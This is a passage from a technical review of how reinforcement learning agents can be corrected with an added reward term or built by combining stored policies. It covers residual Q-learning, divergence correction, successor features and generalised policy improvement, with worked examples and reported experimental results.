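| Motorway driving | Lane position (1 = always rightmost) | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Driving up a hill | Pushes in the unwanted direction per run | 42.3 | 37.9 | 27.9 |
| Parking | Runs without touching a slot boundary | 57.6% | 96.1% | 74.2% |

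The corrected agents completed the original tasks almost as often as before. The success rate stayed at 97 per cent on the motorway and fell from 99.1 to 98.7 per cent in parking. In the two tasks with discrete actions (the pole and the motorway), the corrected agents behaved almost exactly like the retrained ones, as the theory predicts. They matched less closely in the tasks with continuous actions. The corrected hill-climbing agent improved less than a third as much as the retrained one, and the corrected parking agent touched fewer boundaries than the retrained one but took longer to park. Li and colleagues attribute these differences to approximation errors in the neural networks.

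They repeated the tests with base policies that had only learned to imitate the first set. In the parking task, the imitator succeeded only 71 per cent of the time. The correction raised this to 84 per cent, even though it contained no reward for parking. They say the boundary penalty helped the car stop in the right place by keeping it inside the slot once it got there. They recommend including any obvious part of the base task, such as avoiding collisions, in the correction term when the base policy is weak.

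Li and colleagues also tried a shortcut on the parking task. They computed the correction's action value as if the correction were the agent's only reward, then combined it with the base policy. The agent parked successfully in 84 per cent of runs and avoided the boundaries in 70 per cent, compared with 99 and 96 per cent for residual Q-learning. In the two rooms, the shortcut would send the agent through door B 52 per cent of the time instead of 81. This is because it computes door A's value as though the agent would nearly always take red there, when the base reward will make it take green half the time.

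Using the log-probability as a reward failed on the parking task. Adding a KL penalty to the reward also failed, with a success rate close to zero throughout training. Li and colleagues argue that staying close to the base policy's probabilities does not guarantee that the agent can still park. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the log-probability version also failed, even though in theory it has the same solution as residual Q-learning. It probably failed because its network has to learn the combined value of $Q_R$ and the log-probability, whereas in residual Q-learning the network has to learn only $Q_R$ and can look up the log-probability exactly.

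### Tests on simulated robots

Residual Q-learning works with action values, but many robots and language models learn by policy-gradient methods. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, brought the correction to these methods by using the log-probability as a reward. At each step their agent receives

$$c(s,a) + w\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a|s) - \alpha_{\text{new}} \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s),$$

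where the last term is the entropy bonus.

If the two weights are equal, the last two terms together are a KL penalty for leaving the base policy, so a KL penalty is a special case of the residual method. If the penalty's weight equals the base policy's temperature and the other assumptions hold, an agent trained with it maximises exactly the base reward plus the correction term. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty, often described as a way to stop an agent from drifting too far, can also be understood as a way to add the correction to the base reward. They also conclude that setting the two weights separately may help, because real base policies don't meet the assumptions.

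They tested this on three robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah runs on two legs, and the correction penalised the angle of a hind-leg joint, as if its motor were broken. Ant walks forwards on four legs, and the correction rewarded it for moving sideways. Hopper jumps forwards on one leg, and the correction rewarded height. The table gives the sum of the base reward and the correction term. The standard deviations are over 500 runs of the best-performing versions from five rounds of training.

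| Robot | Before correction | Correction term only | KL penalty | Residual method | Retrained on both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5357 ± 378 | −1314 ± 252 | 5419 ± 150 | 5488 ± 76 | 5556 ± 58 |
| Ant | 4875 ± 589 | 4341 ± 1465 | 4019 ± 1103 | 5568 ± 852 | 6185 ± 1142 |
| Hopper | 5134 ± 33 | 3715 ± 7 | 3864 ± 50 | 4401 ± 505 | 5143 ± 35 |

The HalfCheetah results roughly match what the theory predicts. Both corrections raised the total reward, and the residual method gained about two thirds as much as retraining. This difference is small compared with the scatter between runs, and choosing the best versions hides how much results vary between rounds of training.

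In Ant, the residual method raised the total reward and the KL penalty lowered it. The residual method's success was weak, though, because it is meant to preserve the old behaviour and its gain came entirely from moving sideways. The agent's reward on the original task fell from 4581 to 1341, while the retrained agent scored 3543 on that task and still had a higher total.

In Hopper, both corrections lowered the summed reward, the KL penalty by 1269 points and the residual method by 732. Nearly all of the loss was on the original task. The base policy was already nearly optimal for the sum, since retraining gained only 9 points, so the best correction would have changed almost nothing.

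Wang and colleagues attribute these results to the gap between the assumptions and real policies, which are neither fully optimal nor random in the right way. They say that setting the two weights separately can compensate for this gap, as in Ant, but can also give poor results when the gap is too large, as in Hopper.

The weights support this explanation. In Ant, the residual method weighted the log-probability a hundred times more heavily than the KL penalty did. If the assumptions had held, this would have counted the base reward a hundred times over, and the agent would hardly have changed its behaviour. It lost most of its forward movement instead, so the log-probabilities can't have carried much information about the base reward.

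A likely reason is that each policy draws its actions from a bell curve whose width is the same in every state. An entropy-regularised optimal policy would have a narrow curve where a mistake loses a lot of reward and a wide one where it doesn't. With a fixed width, a deviation of a given size is penalised equally whether the robot is about to fall or standing safely. Wang and colleagues kept the fixed width because it trained better. In HalfCheetah, policies with a fixed width averaged 4994 on the base task, against 2622 for policies that could vary it. This choice may also have made the base policy harder to correct.

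### Correcting a policy at run time

An agent can also apply the correction while it acts, with no further training of its policy. For discrete actions, Li and colleagues did this with a tree search over possible futures, and on the motorway it worked about as well as training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Residual-MPPI*, extended the idea to continuous actions. Their planner needs the base policy's probabilities and a dynamics model, meaning a program that predicts the next state. It starts from the actions the base policy would take over the next few steps, tries many random variations in the model and gives each one the score

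$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + w\alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a_t|s_t)\big).$$

It then averages the variations, giving much more weight to those with high scores, and plans again as the situation develops.

For a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, log-probabilities have an advantage even over the true base reward, which omits whatever comes after those steps. In a deterministic environment, the shaping terms in the log-probabilities sum over $T$ steps to $\gamma^T V_{\text{base}}(s_T) - V_{\text{base}}(s_0)$, because the intermediate values cancel. The score therefore includes the base task's value beyond the last planned step. It does not include the correction's later value, so the planner still has to look far enough ahead to reach the outcomes the correction concerns.

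On four MuJoCo robots, Residual-MPPI beat a planner that used the true base reward but no estimate of later value. It also beat a planner that used both the true base reward and a learned value function, probably because the value function was inaccurate. In theory, that planner should rank plans in the same order as Residual-MPPI if the weights match. A planner that left out the log-probabilities did equally well on three of the robots, presumably because its search also started from the base policy's actions. The log-probabilities made a clear difference only in Ant, where the total reward was 6847 with them, 6104 without them, and 6334 for the base policy before correction.

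The two rewards were badly balanced for the fourth robot, Swimmer. The correction penalised the angle of a joint that the robot uses to swim. Retraining on both rewards raised their total from −245 to −4, but the robot practically stopped swimming. Residual-MPPI reached only −60 but kept most of the swimming, so a designer might well prefer its result despite the lower total.

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test on GT Sophy 1.0, an agent that has beaten the best human players of the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. The agent often cuts across the grass, which would be risky in a real car, so the correction penalised leaving the track. They had access to the agent's policy but not to its value function.

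| Method | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off the track per lap |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy 1.0 | 117.8 | 93.1 |
| Residual-MPPI | 123.3 | 9.0 |
| Residual-MPPI, updated dynamics model | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Residual Q-learning, 80,000 laps | 130.0 | 0.9 |

The planner's dynamics model needed about 2,000 laps of data, and the update needed about 100 more. After 2,000 laps, residual Q-learning could not complete a lap, and after 80,000 it drove very cautiously. Without the log-probabilities, the planner drove off the track at the first corner and never finished a lap.

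## If two rewards are added, can their values or policies be added too?

The values of two rewards add for any fixed policy, but their optimal values usually do not. This is a problem for a designer who has trained one agent on the base reward and another on the correction term and wants to combine them without further training. It is also why Li and colleagues' shortcut on the parking task did worse than residual Q-learning.

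### Values under a fixed policy

If an agent follows the same policy $\pi$ throughout, then

$$Q^\pi_{r+c}(s,a) = Q^\pi_r(s,a) + Q^\pi_c(s,a).$$

In the two rooms, an agent that always enters B and takes yellow earns 0.75 from the base reward and 0.75 from the correction term, for a total of 1.5.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use this fact to find out why agents behave as they do. In one environment, an agent that lands a spacecraft gets a reward that sums bonuses for landing, staying upright and approaching the pad, and penalties for crashing and burning fuel. The value network has a separate output for each component, and the algorithm adds the outputs before it improves the policy. Each output is the current policy's value on one component, so the sum is that policy's value on the total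 reward. Learning many values is harder than learning one. The simplest version did clearly worse than the standard algorithm across eight environments, but a version with two changes to the training did slightly better.

They also measure each component's influence, which is how far the agent's choice of action would shift without it. A component can have a large value but little influence if the agent receives about the same amount of that reward whatever it does. In one run of a two-legged walking robot, the reward for moving forward dominated most decisions, but the penalty for falling mattered more when the robot was about to fall into a pit. A designer could use the same measure to see where a correction term affects behaviour.

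But these values hold only for the current policy. The base agent takes green in room A and would take far green in room B, so under the base policy the correction term has zero value in both rooms. Adding this to the base values leaves A with the higher value, 1 compared with 0.9. B would have the higher value only after the agent switched to yellow there and evaluated its new policy.

### Why the best values do not add

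The designer could instead ask how much reward an agent could get from the correction term if it pursued only that term. The table compares the possible answers for a plain maximiser.

| Door | Best base value | Correction under the base policy | Correction's own best value | Change actually needed | Best corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

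Adding the two best values gives 2 for A, which counts both green and red, and 1.8 for B, so the agent enters A, which is the wrong room. In general,

$$\max_a \big[Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a)\big] \;\le\; \max_a Q_1(s,a) + \max_a Q_2(s,a),$$

because on the left a single action has to serve both rewards, while on the right each reward gets its own. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for a plain maximiser and any positive weights on the rewards, the inequality carries over from one decision to the whole problem.

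The overestimate is 1 for door A but only 0.3 for door B, and this difference is enough to reverse their order. If the overestimate were the same for every action, the order would not change.

The change needed depends on both rewards, so we can't calculate it from the correction term alone. In room B, the agent gains 0.75 from the correction by taking yellow and gives up 0.15 of base reward by leaving far green, a net gain of 0.6. In room A, it could gain 1 by taking red but would give up 1 of base reward by leaving green, a net gain of zero. These net gains are the correction's value to an agent that still has its old task to do.

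### Averaging the values of entropy-regularised agents

An entropy-regularised agent spreads its choices over several good actions, so two such agents are more likely to have some good actions in common. Haarnoja and colleagues used this to combine robot skills. They trained a separate agent for each task, averaged the agents' action values and derived a new policy from the average. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt et al., 2019) calls this approach "compositional optimism" because it assumes the agent can collect the best return on both tasks at once.

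Averaging two agents' action values also adds their policies, in the sense that it averages their log-probabilities. This is the same as multiplying the square roots of their probabilities and rescaling. The combined task's reward is then the average of the two rewards rather than their sum. For an entropy-regularised agent, optimising the average is like optimising the sum at twice the temperature.

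In a simulated test, one agent learned to push a cylinder to a vertical line on a table, and another learned to push it to a horizontal line. Each could choose any point on its line. The averaged policy pushed the cylinder toward the point where the lines crossed. Over three pairs of lines, the cylinder ended up 0.09 to 0.15 units from that point on average, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for agents trained directly on the combined task.

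Haarnoja and colleagues then tried the method on a real robot arm. One policy stacked Lego blocks and the other avoided an obstacle. With the obstacle in place, the stacking policy hit it on all ten attempts and still stacked the blocks on three of them. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The averaged policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time.

They also proved a limit on how much the averaged policy can lose. The limit grows with the divergence between the two original policies, which measures how little their action probabilities overlap. Two different deterministic policies have infinite divergence, so the proof gives no guarantee for agents that always take the highest-valued action. Yet one of the algorithms they compared trains deterministic policies, and averaging worked about as well for it on the cylinder task. The two pushing tasks were easy to reconcile,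 since reaching one line doesn't stop the cylinder from reaching the other.

### Correcting for disagreement

Hunt and colleagues found the exact size of the error. Let $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be the optimal action values for two rewards, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ the corresponding policies, and $b$ the weight on the first reward, between 0 and 1. The optimal action value for the reward $b r_1 + (1-b) r_2$ is

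$$Q_b(s,a) = b\,Q_1(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2(s,a) - C_b(s,a),$$

where the correction satisfies

$$C_b(s,a) = -\alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \pi_1(a'|s')^{b}\, \pi_2(a'|s')^{1-b}\, e^{-C_b(s',a')/\alpha}\Big].$$

The correction for an action is computed from the state that follows it. For each action available in that state, we multiply the two policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of that policy's weight, and reduce the product if the action leads to more disagreement later. We then add up the products and take the logarithm of the sum. If the policies are the same from then on, the sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so no correction is needed. The less the policies overlap, the smaller the sum and the larger the correction. The correction is roughly a discounted sum of the divergences between the two policies over the states ahead.

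The proof starts from the averaged action values and repeatedly updates them with the Bellman equation for the averaged reward. Because each policy is $\exp((Q-V)/\alpha)$, the exponential of the averaged action value splits into the exponential of the averaged state value and a product of the two policies. Discounting the averaged state values and adding the averaged rewards recovers the averaged action values. The remaining term, the logarithm of the summed products, is the correction after one update. Each further update has the same form, and the updates converge to the optimal values.

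The proof also works for the plain sum of a base reward and a correction term, where both exponents equal 1. In that case, if there are no later decisions, the summed product is the probability that the two policies would pick the same action if they chose independently. The table applies this to the two rooms at a temperature of 0.25.

| Door | Sum of separate values | Chance that the policies pick the same prize | Amount to subtract | Corrected value |
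|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.01 | 3.5% | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| B | 2.03 | 14.3% | 0.49 | 1.54 |

In room A, one policy almost always takes green and the other almost always takes red. In room B, both take yellow about a third of the time. The amount to subtract from the plain sum is the temperature times the logarithm of 1 over the chance that the two policies agree. Subtracting this also removes an entropy bonus that the plain sum includes twice. The agent then enters B 81 per cent of the time instead of 52. Residual Q-learning achieved the same result with a different method.

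Adding the two policies' log-probabilities can still give the right behaviour when the values are wrong, provided that $C$ is the same for every action in a state. At the doors, $C$ differs between actions. Multiplying two language models' probabilities for each next token carries the same risk, since each token affects the later choices.

An agent can learn $C$ from the experience stored while the original two agents were training, without seeing any rewards. But it needs a separate correction for each pair of policies, and learning becomes much harder with more than two policies. For one base agent and one correction term, the corrective value $K$ from Adamczyk and colleagues is simpler because it doesn't require training a second agent on the correction term alone. Divergence correction is more useful to a designer who wants to try many weightings of skills that are already trained. Adamczyk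 and colleagues also extend divergence correction from weighted averages to any function of several rewards.

### Tests on grids and simulated robots

Hunt and colleagues compared divergence correction with averaging and generalised policy improvement (GPI), which chooses, in each state, the action with the highest estimated value under any of the stored policies. On the simulated robots, they also tested a fourth method, a network that directly learns the action values for every weighting of the two rewards.

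They began with an agent that moves diagonally on an 8×8 grid. In the left-right test, one task rewarded the left side and the other the right. The averaged policy did not head clearly for either side, while GPI followed one of the old policies and did well. In the left-up test, a single corner satisfied both tasks. Averaging did well there, but GPI did not consistently head for the corner, because neither old policy had been trained to prefer it.

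The "tricky" test has the same structure as the two rooms. The bottom left corner had a separate reward of 1 for each task, but the agent could not collect both. The top right corner gave a reward of 0.75 on both tasks. Both old policies headed for the bottom left, so they agreed across much of the grid and disagreed only once they arrived. Averaging and GPI both sent the agent to the wrong corner. Divergence correction accounted for the later disagreement in the earlier decisions and found the best policy in all three tests.

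The robot tests used the same "tricky" pattern of rewards, except for the last, in which the two tasks had no shared solution.

| Test | Averaging | GPI | Divergence correction | Learning every weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving on a plane | Poor | Missed the shared target | Reached the shared target | Reached the shared target |
| Robot arm with five joints | Mostly reached a target for one task | Mostly reached a target for one task | Reached the shared target | Reached the shared target, lower returns |
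| Jumping ball | Poor | Largely succeeded | Largely succeeded | Largely succeeded |
| Four-legged "ant" | Poor | Almost always reached the shared target | Almost always reached the shared target | Poor |
| Ant, no shared solution | Stopped between the two targets | Good | Good | Slightly worse |

In the test with the moving point, the averaged values at the starting position favoured moving left and down, towards the two separate rewards. The learned correction was large for those movements, and subtracting it made the agent go up instead.

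GPI's success on the ball and the ant is consistent with its failure on the grid. Hunt and colleagues report that its performance depended noticeably on the temperature, which they had to tune for each robot. If the temperature was too low, the original policies often found only one solution and all the methods behaved alike, and if it was too high, the policies were too random to do well.

In the robot arm and jumping ball tasks, the agents didn't explore enough by themselves, so Hunt and colleagues trained an extra policy to visit the shared target and added its experience to the stored data. They did not use this policy in the final tests. Still, a designer who doesn't know where the compromise is would find it harder to collect such data.

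Hunt and colleagues also tried a simpler version that learns the correction only for equal weights and multiplies it by $4b(1-b)$ for other weights. With weights of one quarter and three quarters, it uses 75 per cent of the correction for equal weights. The formula would be exact if both policies were bell curves of the same width and the correction did not depend on the action. These assumptions are unrealistic, but the simpler version did almost as well as the full one except on the moving point. There it also did well once they stopped its values from falling below GPI's.

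### Problems in which composition is exact

In some problems, an agent can combine old solutions with no error and no further learning. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009), describes a class in which the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. It pays a KL penalty for departing from what the system would do by itself, a running cost $q$ in each state and a final cost when the run ends. If $z(s)$ is the exponential of the optimal value, the Bellman equation becomes

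$$z(s) = e^{-q(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s'|s)\, z(s'),$$

where $p$ gives the system's behaviour without control. The equation is linear, so a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution.

Suppose several problems share the same dynamics and running costs but have different final costs. If the exponentiated final values of a new problem are a weighted sum of the old ones, then its $z$ in every state is the same weighted sum of the old problems' $z$. The new policy is a weighted average of the old policies' probabilities, rather than a sum of their logarithms. Each old policy's share of the average is proportional to its weight in the sum times its $z$ in the current state, so the mixture changes as the agent moves.

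van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carried this over to agents that choose among ordinary actions, for problems with deterministic dynamics, no discount and rewards that differ only in the final states. The combined action value is

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha \log \sum_k w_k\, e^{Q_k(s,a)/\alpha},$$

provided that the final rewards combine in the same way. As the temperature falls to zero, this becomes the largest of the old action values.

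A soft maximum of rewards describes an agent that should achieve one goal or another. In Todorov's example, a simulated arm reaches for one of two targets and can switch to the other if something pushes the hand. Most corrections require two things together, such as reaching the destination and keeping off the grass. In the two rooms, taking the larger of the two separate values gives 1 for A and 0.9 for B. Those values are correct if the reward for each prize is the larger of its two amounts, but the designer wanted the sum.

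The linear equation can still handle an added term if the term applies only to final outcomes and the agent keeps a separate solution for each outcome. Adding $c$ to an outcome's reward multiplies that outcome's weight by $e^{c/\alpha}$. At a temperature of 0.25, green contributes 54.6 to room A's exponentiated value and red contributes 1. The correction of 1 for red multiplies red's share by 54.6, so the total becomes 109.2. The new value of room A is 0.25 × ln 109.2, or 1.17, the same as before, with no further training. Van Niekerk and colleagues required the weights to sum to 1, which this reweighting would usually violate. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023) showed in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* that the requirement is unnecessary.

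Storing one solution per outcome can take a lot of memory. In a test with 4,163 final states, Todorov compressed the solutions to 70 components and got nearly optimal control everywhere except close to the final states. The restriction to final outcomes is harder to avoid, because changing a running cost, such as a penalty for every second on a motorway ramp, changes the equation itself.

### Bounds on the error

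When composition isn't exact, the old values still bound the new ones. For a plain maximiser, the sum of the optimal values is an upper bound. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* gets a lower bound by subtracting the value of an imaginary task whose reward at each step is the overestimate that arises there. In the two rooms, this subtracts 1 from A's total of 2 and 0.3 from B's total of 1.8, which gives the exact values. In longer problems the bound is usually looser, because the best policy for the imaginary task follows the path with the largest total overestimate, which the real agent may never take. An agent also has to learn the value of the imaginary task.

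Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni give bounds that need no such learning and work for any guess $Q$ at the optimal values, including a sum of old ones. For an entropy-regularised agent, let $V$ be the soft maximum of the guess in each state, and let

$$\Delta(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - Q(s,a)$$

be the amount by which the guess fails to satisfy the Bellman equation. The true optimal value then lies between

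$$r(s,a) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \frac{\min \Delta}{1-\gamma}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad r(s,a) + \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \frac{\max \Delta}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where the minimum and maximum run over all states and actions.

If the guess is a sum of old values, $\Delta$ is zero where the next decision causes no overestimate and negative where it does. The most negative $\Delta$ anywhere in the environment reduces the lower bound everywhere. With a discount of 0.99, an overestimate of 1 point at a single junction can reduce the lower bound by 99 points, even for actions that never lead there. The bounds are more useful during training, as the guess improves and the bounds get closer to the true values. In a small maze, learning converged faster when the algorithm moved any estimate outside the bounds to the nearest bound.

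The same paper shows how a plain maximiser can correct a sum of old values exactly. The agent uses the best summed action value in each state as a shaping potential and learns the value of the shaped task. In the two rooms, the potential is 2 at the start, 1 in room A and 1.5 in room B. Shaping therefore adds −1 to the reward for entering A and −0.5 to the reward for entering B, and every later choice is worth at most 0. Adding back the starting potential of 2 gives the correct values, 1 for A and 1.5 for B. The agent must still learn the shaped task, so the old values may shorten its training but can't replace it.

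## How far do successor features and generalised policy improvement carry a correction?

Adding optimal values for two rewards can lead an agent to choose the wrong action, but a fixed policy's value under the summed reward is the sum of its values under each. An agent can therefore store several policies, calculate their values under the corrected reward without further training, and in each state take the action with the highest value under any of them. The resulting policy is never worse than the best stored policy, but it can be much worse than the optimal one.

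### The value of a fixed policy

Suppose the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe what happened in that step. If $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights, then $r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$, where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the products. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, put this into the definition of the action value. For a fixed policy $\pi$,

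$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi[\phi_1 \cdot w + \gamma\, \phi_2 \cdot w + \dots] = \mathbb{E}^\pi[\phi_1 + \gamma \phi_2 + \dots] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w,$$

where $\phi_1$ is the list of features at the first step, $\phi_2$ at the second, and so on. The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the policy's successor features, the expected discounted sum of each feature. They obey a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so any method that learns action values can learn them too.

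The weights don't appear in $\psi^\pi$, so if a correction changes them, the agent can compute the policy's exact new value by multiplying the same successor features by the new weights.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* that rewards can themselves be features. The successor features are then ordinary action values, one for each reward. For a correction, the obvious features are the base reward and the correction term. The base agent has weights (1, 0), the corrected agent has (1, 1), and a correction at half strength has (1, 0.5). A designer can try many sizes of correction this way with almost no extra computation.

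### Choosing among stored policies

Generalised policy improvement (GPI), which Hunt and colleagues tested against averaging, takes the action with the highest value under any stored policy:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

The agent makes this choice again in each state, so it can follow one stored policy for a while and then switch to another. It can also take an action that none of the stored policies would take.

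The GPI theorem, from the 2016 paper, guarantees that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. To see why, let $Q_{\max}$ be the highest stored value of each action. Suppose the agent takes some action $a$, then the GPI action in the next state, and from there collects $Q_{\max}$. For every stored policy $\pi_i$,

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_b Q_{\max}(s',b)\big] \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi_i}(s',\pi_i(s'))\big] = Q^{\pi_i}(s,a).$$

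The left side is therefore at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$. Using the GPI action for one more step never lowers the value, so by repeating the argument for more and more steps, we find that the value of following GPI throughout is also at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$. If the stored values are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, this lower bound drops by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

The two-room example shows what the theorem leaves out. The table gives each door's score under the corrected reward, with weights (1, 1). The first number in each pair is the base reward the policy would collect, and the second is the correction.

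| Stored policy | Features, door A | Features, door B | Score, A | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the base reward | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Trained on the correction term | (0, 1) | (0, 0.9) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Takes yellow in B | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) | 1 | 1.5 |

With only the first two policies, GPI scores A at 1 and B at 0.9, so the agent enters A and misses the yellow prize, worth 1.5. Hunt and colleagues saw the entropy-regularised version of GPI fail in the same way on their "tricky" grid. If the agent were already in room B, GPI would take yellow immediately, because an action's score includes its immediate reward. But yellow is two actions from the start, and GPI scores each action as if the agent will follow one of the stored policies afterwards.

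Adding the third policy repairs the error. The agent could get this policy without training again on the corrected reward, because GPI over the first two policies already takes yellow in room B. It could learn the successor features of that GPI policy and store them, but it would need some experience of room B, which it would not enter on its own.

### How much a correction can cost

Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss relative to the best policy for the new weights. If each stored policy $j$ is optimal for weights $w_j$, then for new weights $w$

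$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big).$$

Here $\lVert w - w_j \rVert$ is the distance between the new weights and the old ones, $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector any step can produce, and $\epsilon$ is again the error in the stored values. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from assuming the worst case at every future step. The 2 appears because a change of reward can raise the best achievable value and lower the old policy's value at the same time.

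With a discount of 0.95, the factor in front is 40. In the two rooms each run yields only one prize, so the same argument gives a factor of 2, and $\phi_{\max}$ is about 1.06. The loss from a correction with a weight of 0.1 is then at most about 0.2. The actual loss is zero, because green remains the best prize until the correction's weight exceeds one third.

For a correction with a weight of 10, the distance from the base weights is 10 and the bound is about 21, more than double the best achievable return. The policy trained on the correction alone lowers the bound to about 2.1. Scaling a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy maximises return, so this policy is optimal for weights (0, 10) as well as (0, 1), and the distance to the nearest stored weights falls to 1. The actual loss is again zero, because red is now the best prize.

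The loss is greatest, at 0.5, when the two rewards have equal weight and a compromise is most valuable. A designer can't use the bound to predict whether GPI will find that compromise. The proof uses only the fact that GPI does no worse than the nearest stored policy, so the bound doesn't include any gain from combining policies.

### Tests with changing rewards

In the first experiment of the 2016 paper, an agent crosses a floor of four rooms to reach a goal and can pick up twelve objects of three kinds. Each kind has a reward between −1 and 1, and these rewards are redrawn at random every 20,000 steps to make a new task, for 250 tasks in all. The agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of one that reused old policies by an earlier method, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. But the GPI agent also trained and stored a new policy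 on every task, so re-scoring old policies can't account for the whole gain.

The second experiment isolates the effect better. A simulated arm with two joints had to reach one of 12 targets but trained on only four of them. As it trained, its performance on the other eight also improved, although it had no policies for them. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so reaching the other eight required new behaviour but no new features.

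The 2018 paper moved the object-collecting task to a three-dimensional room that the agent sees only as 84 × 84 pixel images. Each of four base tasks rewarded collecting one kind of object: televisions, balls, hats or balloons. On nine new tasks, one version of the agent learned only the new weights, by regression on the rewards it received, and chose its actions by GPI. It performed well almost at once, while the comparison agents had to learn the tasks by reinforcement learning over many millions of steps. In some tasks they eventually caught up with it or overtook it.

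A second version used GPI from the start and also trained a policy for the new task. When all the new rewards were positive, the new policy made almost no difference, and the agent kept alternating between its old policies. When some objects carried a penalty, the agent gradually switched to the new policy and did better than with GPI alone. Many corrections are penalties, so this suggests using GPI as a stopgap while the agent trains on the corrected reward.

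### Successor features belong to a policy

The base policy's successor features for door B contain no information about yellow, because that policy takes far green there. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the general point with two small environments that differ only in two rewards. The best first action is the same in both, but its successor features differ because the best second action differs. They conclude that an agent with a new reward can use old successor features only as a starting point for learning.

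One experiment tested an agent that keeps a single set of successor features, without GPI, on a 10 × 10 grid. When the goal moved between the four corners every 100 runs, the agent needed 34.5 steps per run on average, compared with 99.5 for a standard method. But this result depended on the agent returning to random exploration after each move. When it instead took random actions a fixed 30 per cent of the time, it learned the first goal and then ran out of time on the goals in other corners.

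In principle, an agent could store the successor features of every possible policy. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) gives an algorithm that computes this set. For door B, the set is a triangle with corners (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0.75, 0.75), and the points inside it come from policies that choose between prizes at random. For any weights, one of the corners is optimal, so the agent can find the best policy for any correction to those weights. The exact algorithm requires a known model of the environment and, according to the paper, does not scale to large environments.

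Stored successor features also become inaccurate if the dynamics change. In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) derive a GPI bound with an extra loss for the mismatch between old and new dynamics. The bound reduces to the earlier guarantee when the two are the same. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) notes that GPI assumes a single decision maker. If a designer corrects a fleet of cars at once, each car faces traffic that behaves differently from the traffic in which it learned its successor features.

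### Which policies to store

A policy's value from the start of a run is a linear function of the weights, so each stored policy can be plotted as a straight line (or a plane, with more features). The best stored value follows the upper edge of these lines, which has a corner wherever the best stored policy changes. An earlier theorem shows that the largest shortfall from the true optimum always lies at one of these corners. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, use this to decide what to train next.

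Their algorithm first trains one policy for each feature alone. It then trains a policy at the corner with the greatest possible improvement, adds that policy to the set if it is better, and works out the new corners. It repeats these steps until no corner can improve.

In the two rooms, the algorithm starts with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and learns one policy that takes green and one that takes red. Their value lines cross at (0.5, 0.5), where both policies are worth 0.5. Training there produces the yellow policy, worth 0.75. This creates new corners at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Training finds nothing better at either, so the algorithm stops with three policies. At these corners, the correction has one third and three times the weight of the base reward, which are the limits found earlier for yellow to be the best prize.

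The finished collection is a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. Alegre and colleagues prove that GPI over such a set is always optimal. But with a complete set, the agent could do equally well by following the single best policy throughout, so GPI is more useful while the set is incomplete. In a test where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, GPI over the first three policies already reproduced every policy in the complete set. On a robot arm with four targets, the algorithm covered the range of tasks after five policies, while the competing methods had not matched it after 15.

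The analysis covers only weights that are non-negative and add up to 1, but a penalty needs a negative weight. A designer can work around this by adding the negative of a feature as a separate feature, though the set of policies must then cover more combinations of weights.

*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) proves that under stricter conditions $n$ policies are enough for $n$ features. Each policy trains with a positive weight on one feature and negative weights on the others. On a grid with red and green items, one policy collects red and avoids green, and the other does the reverse.

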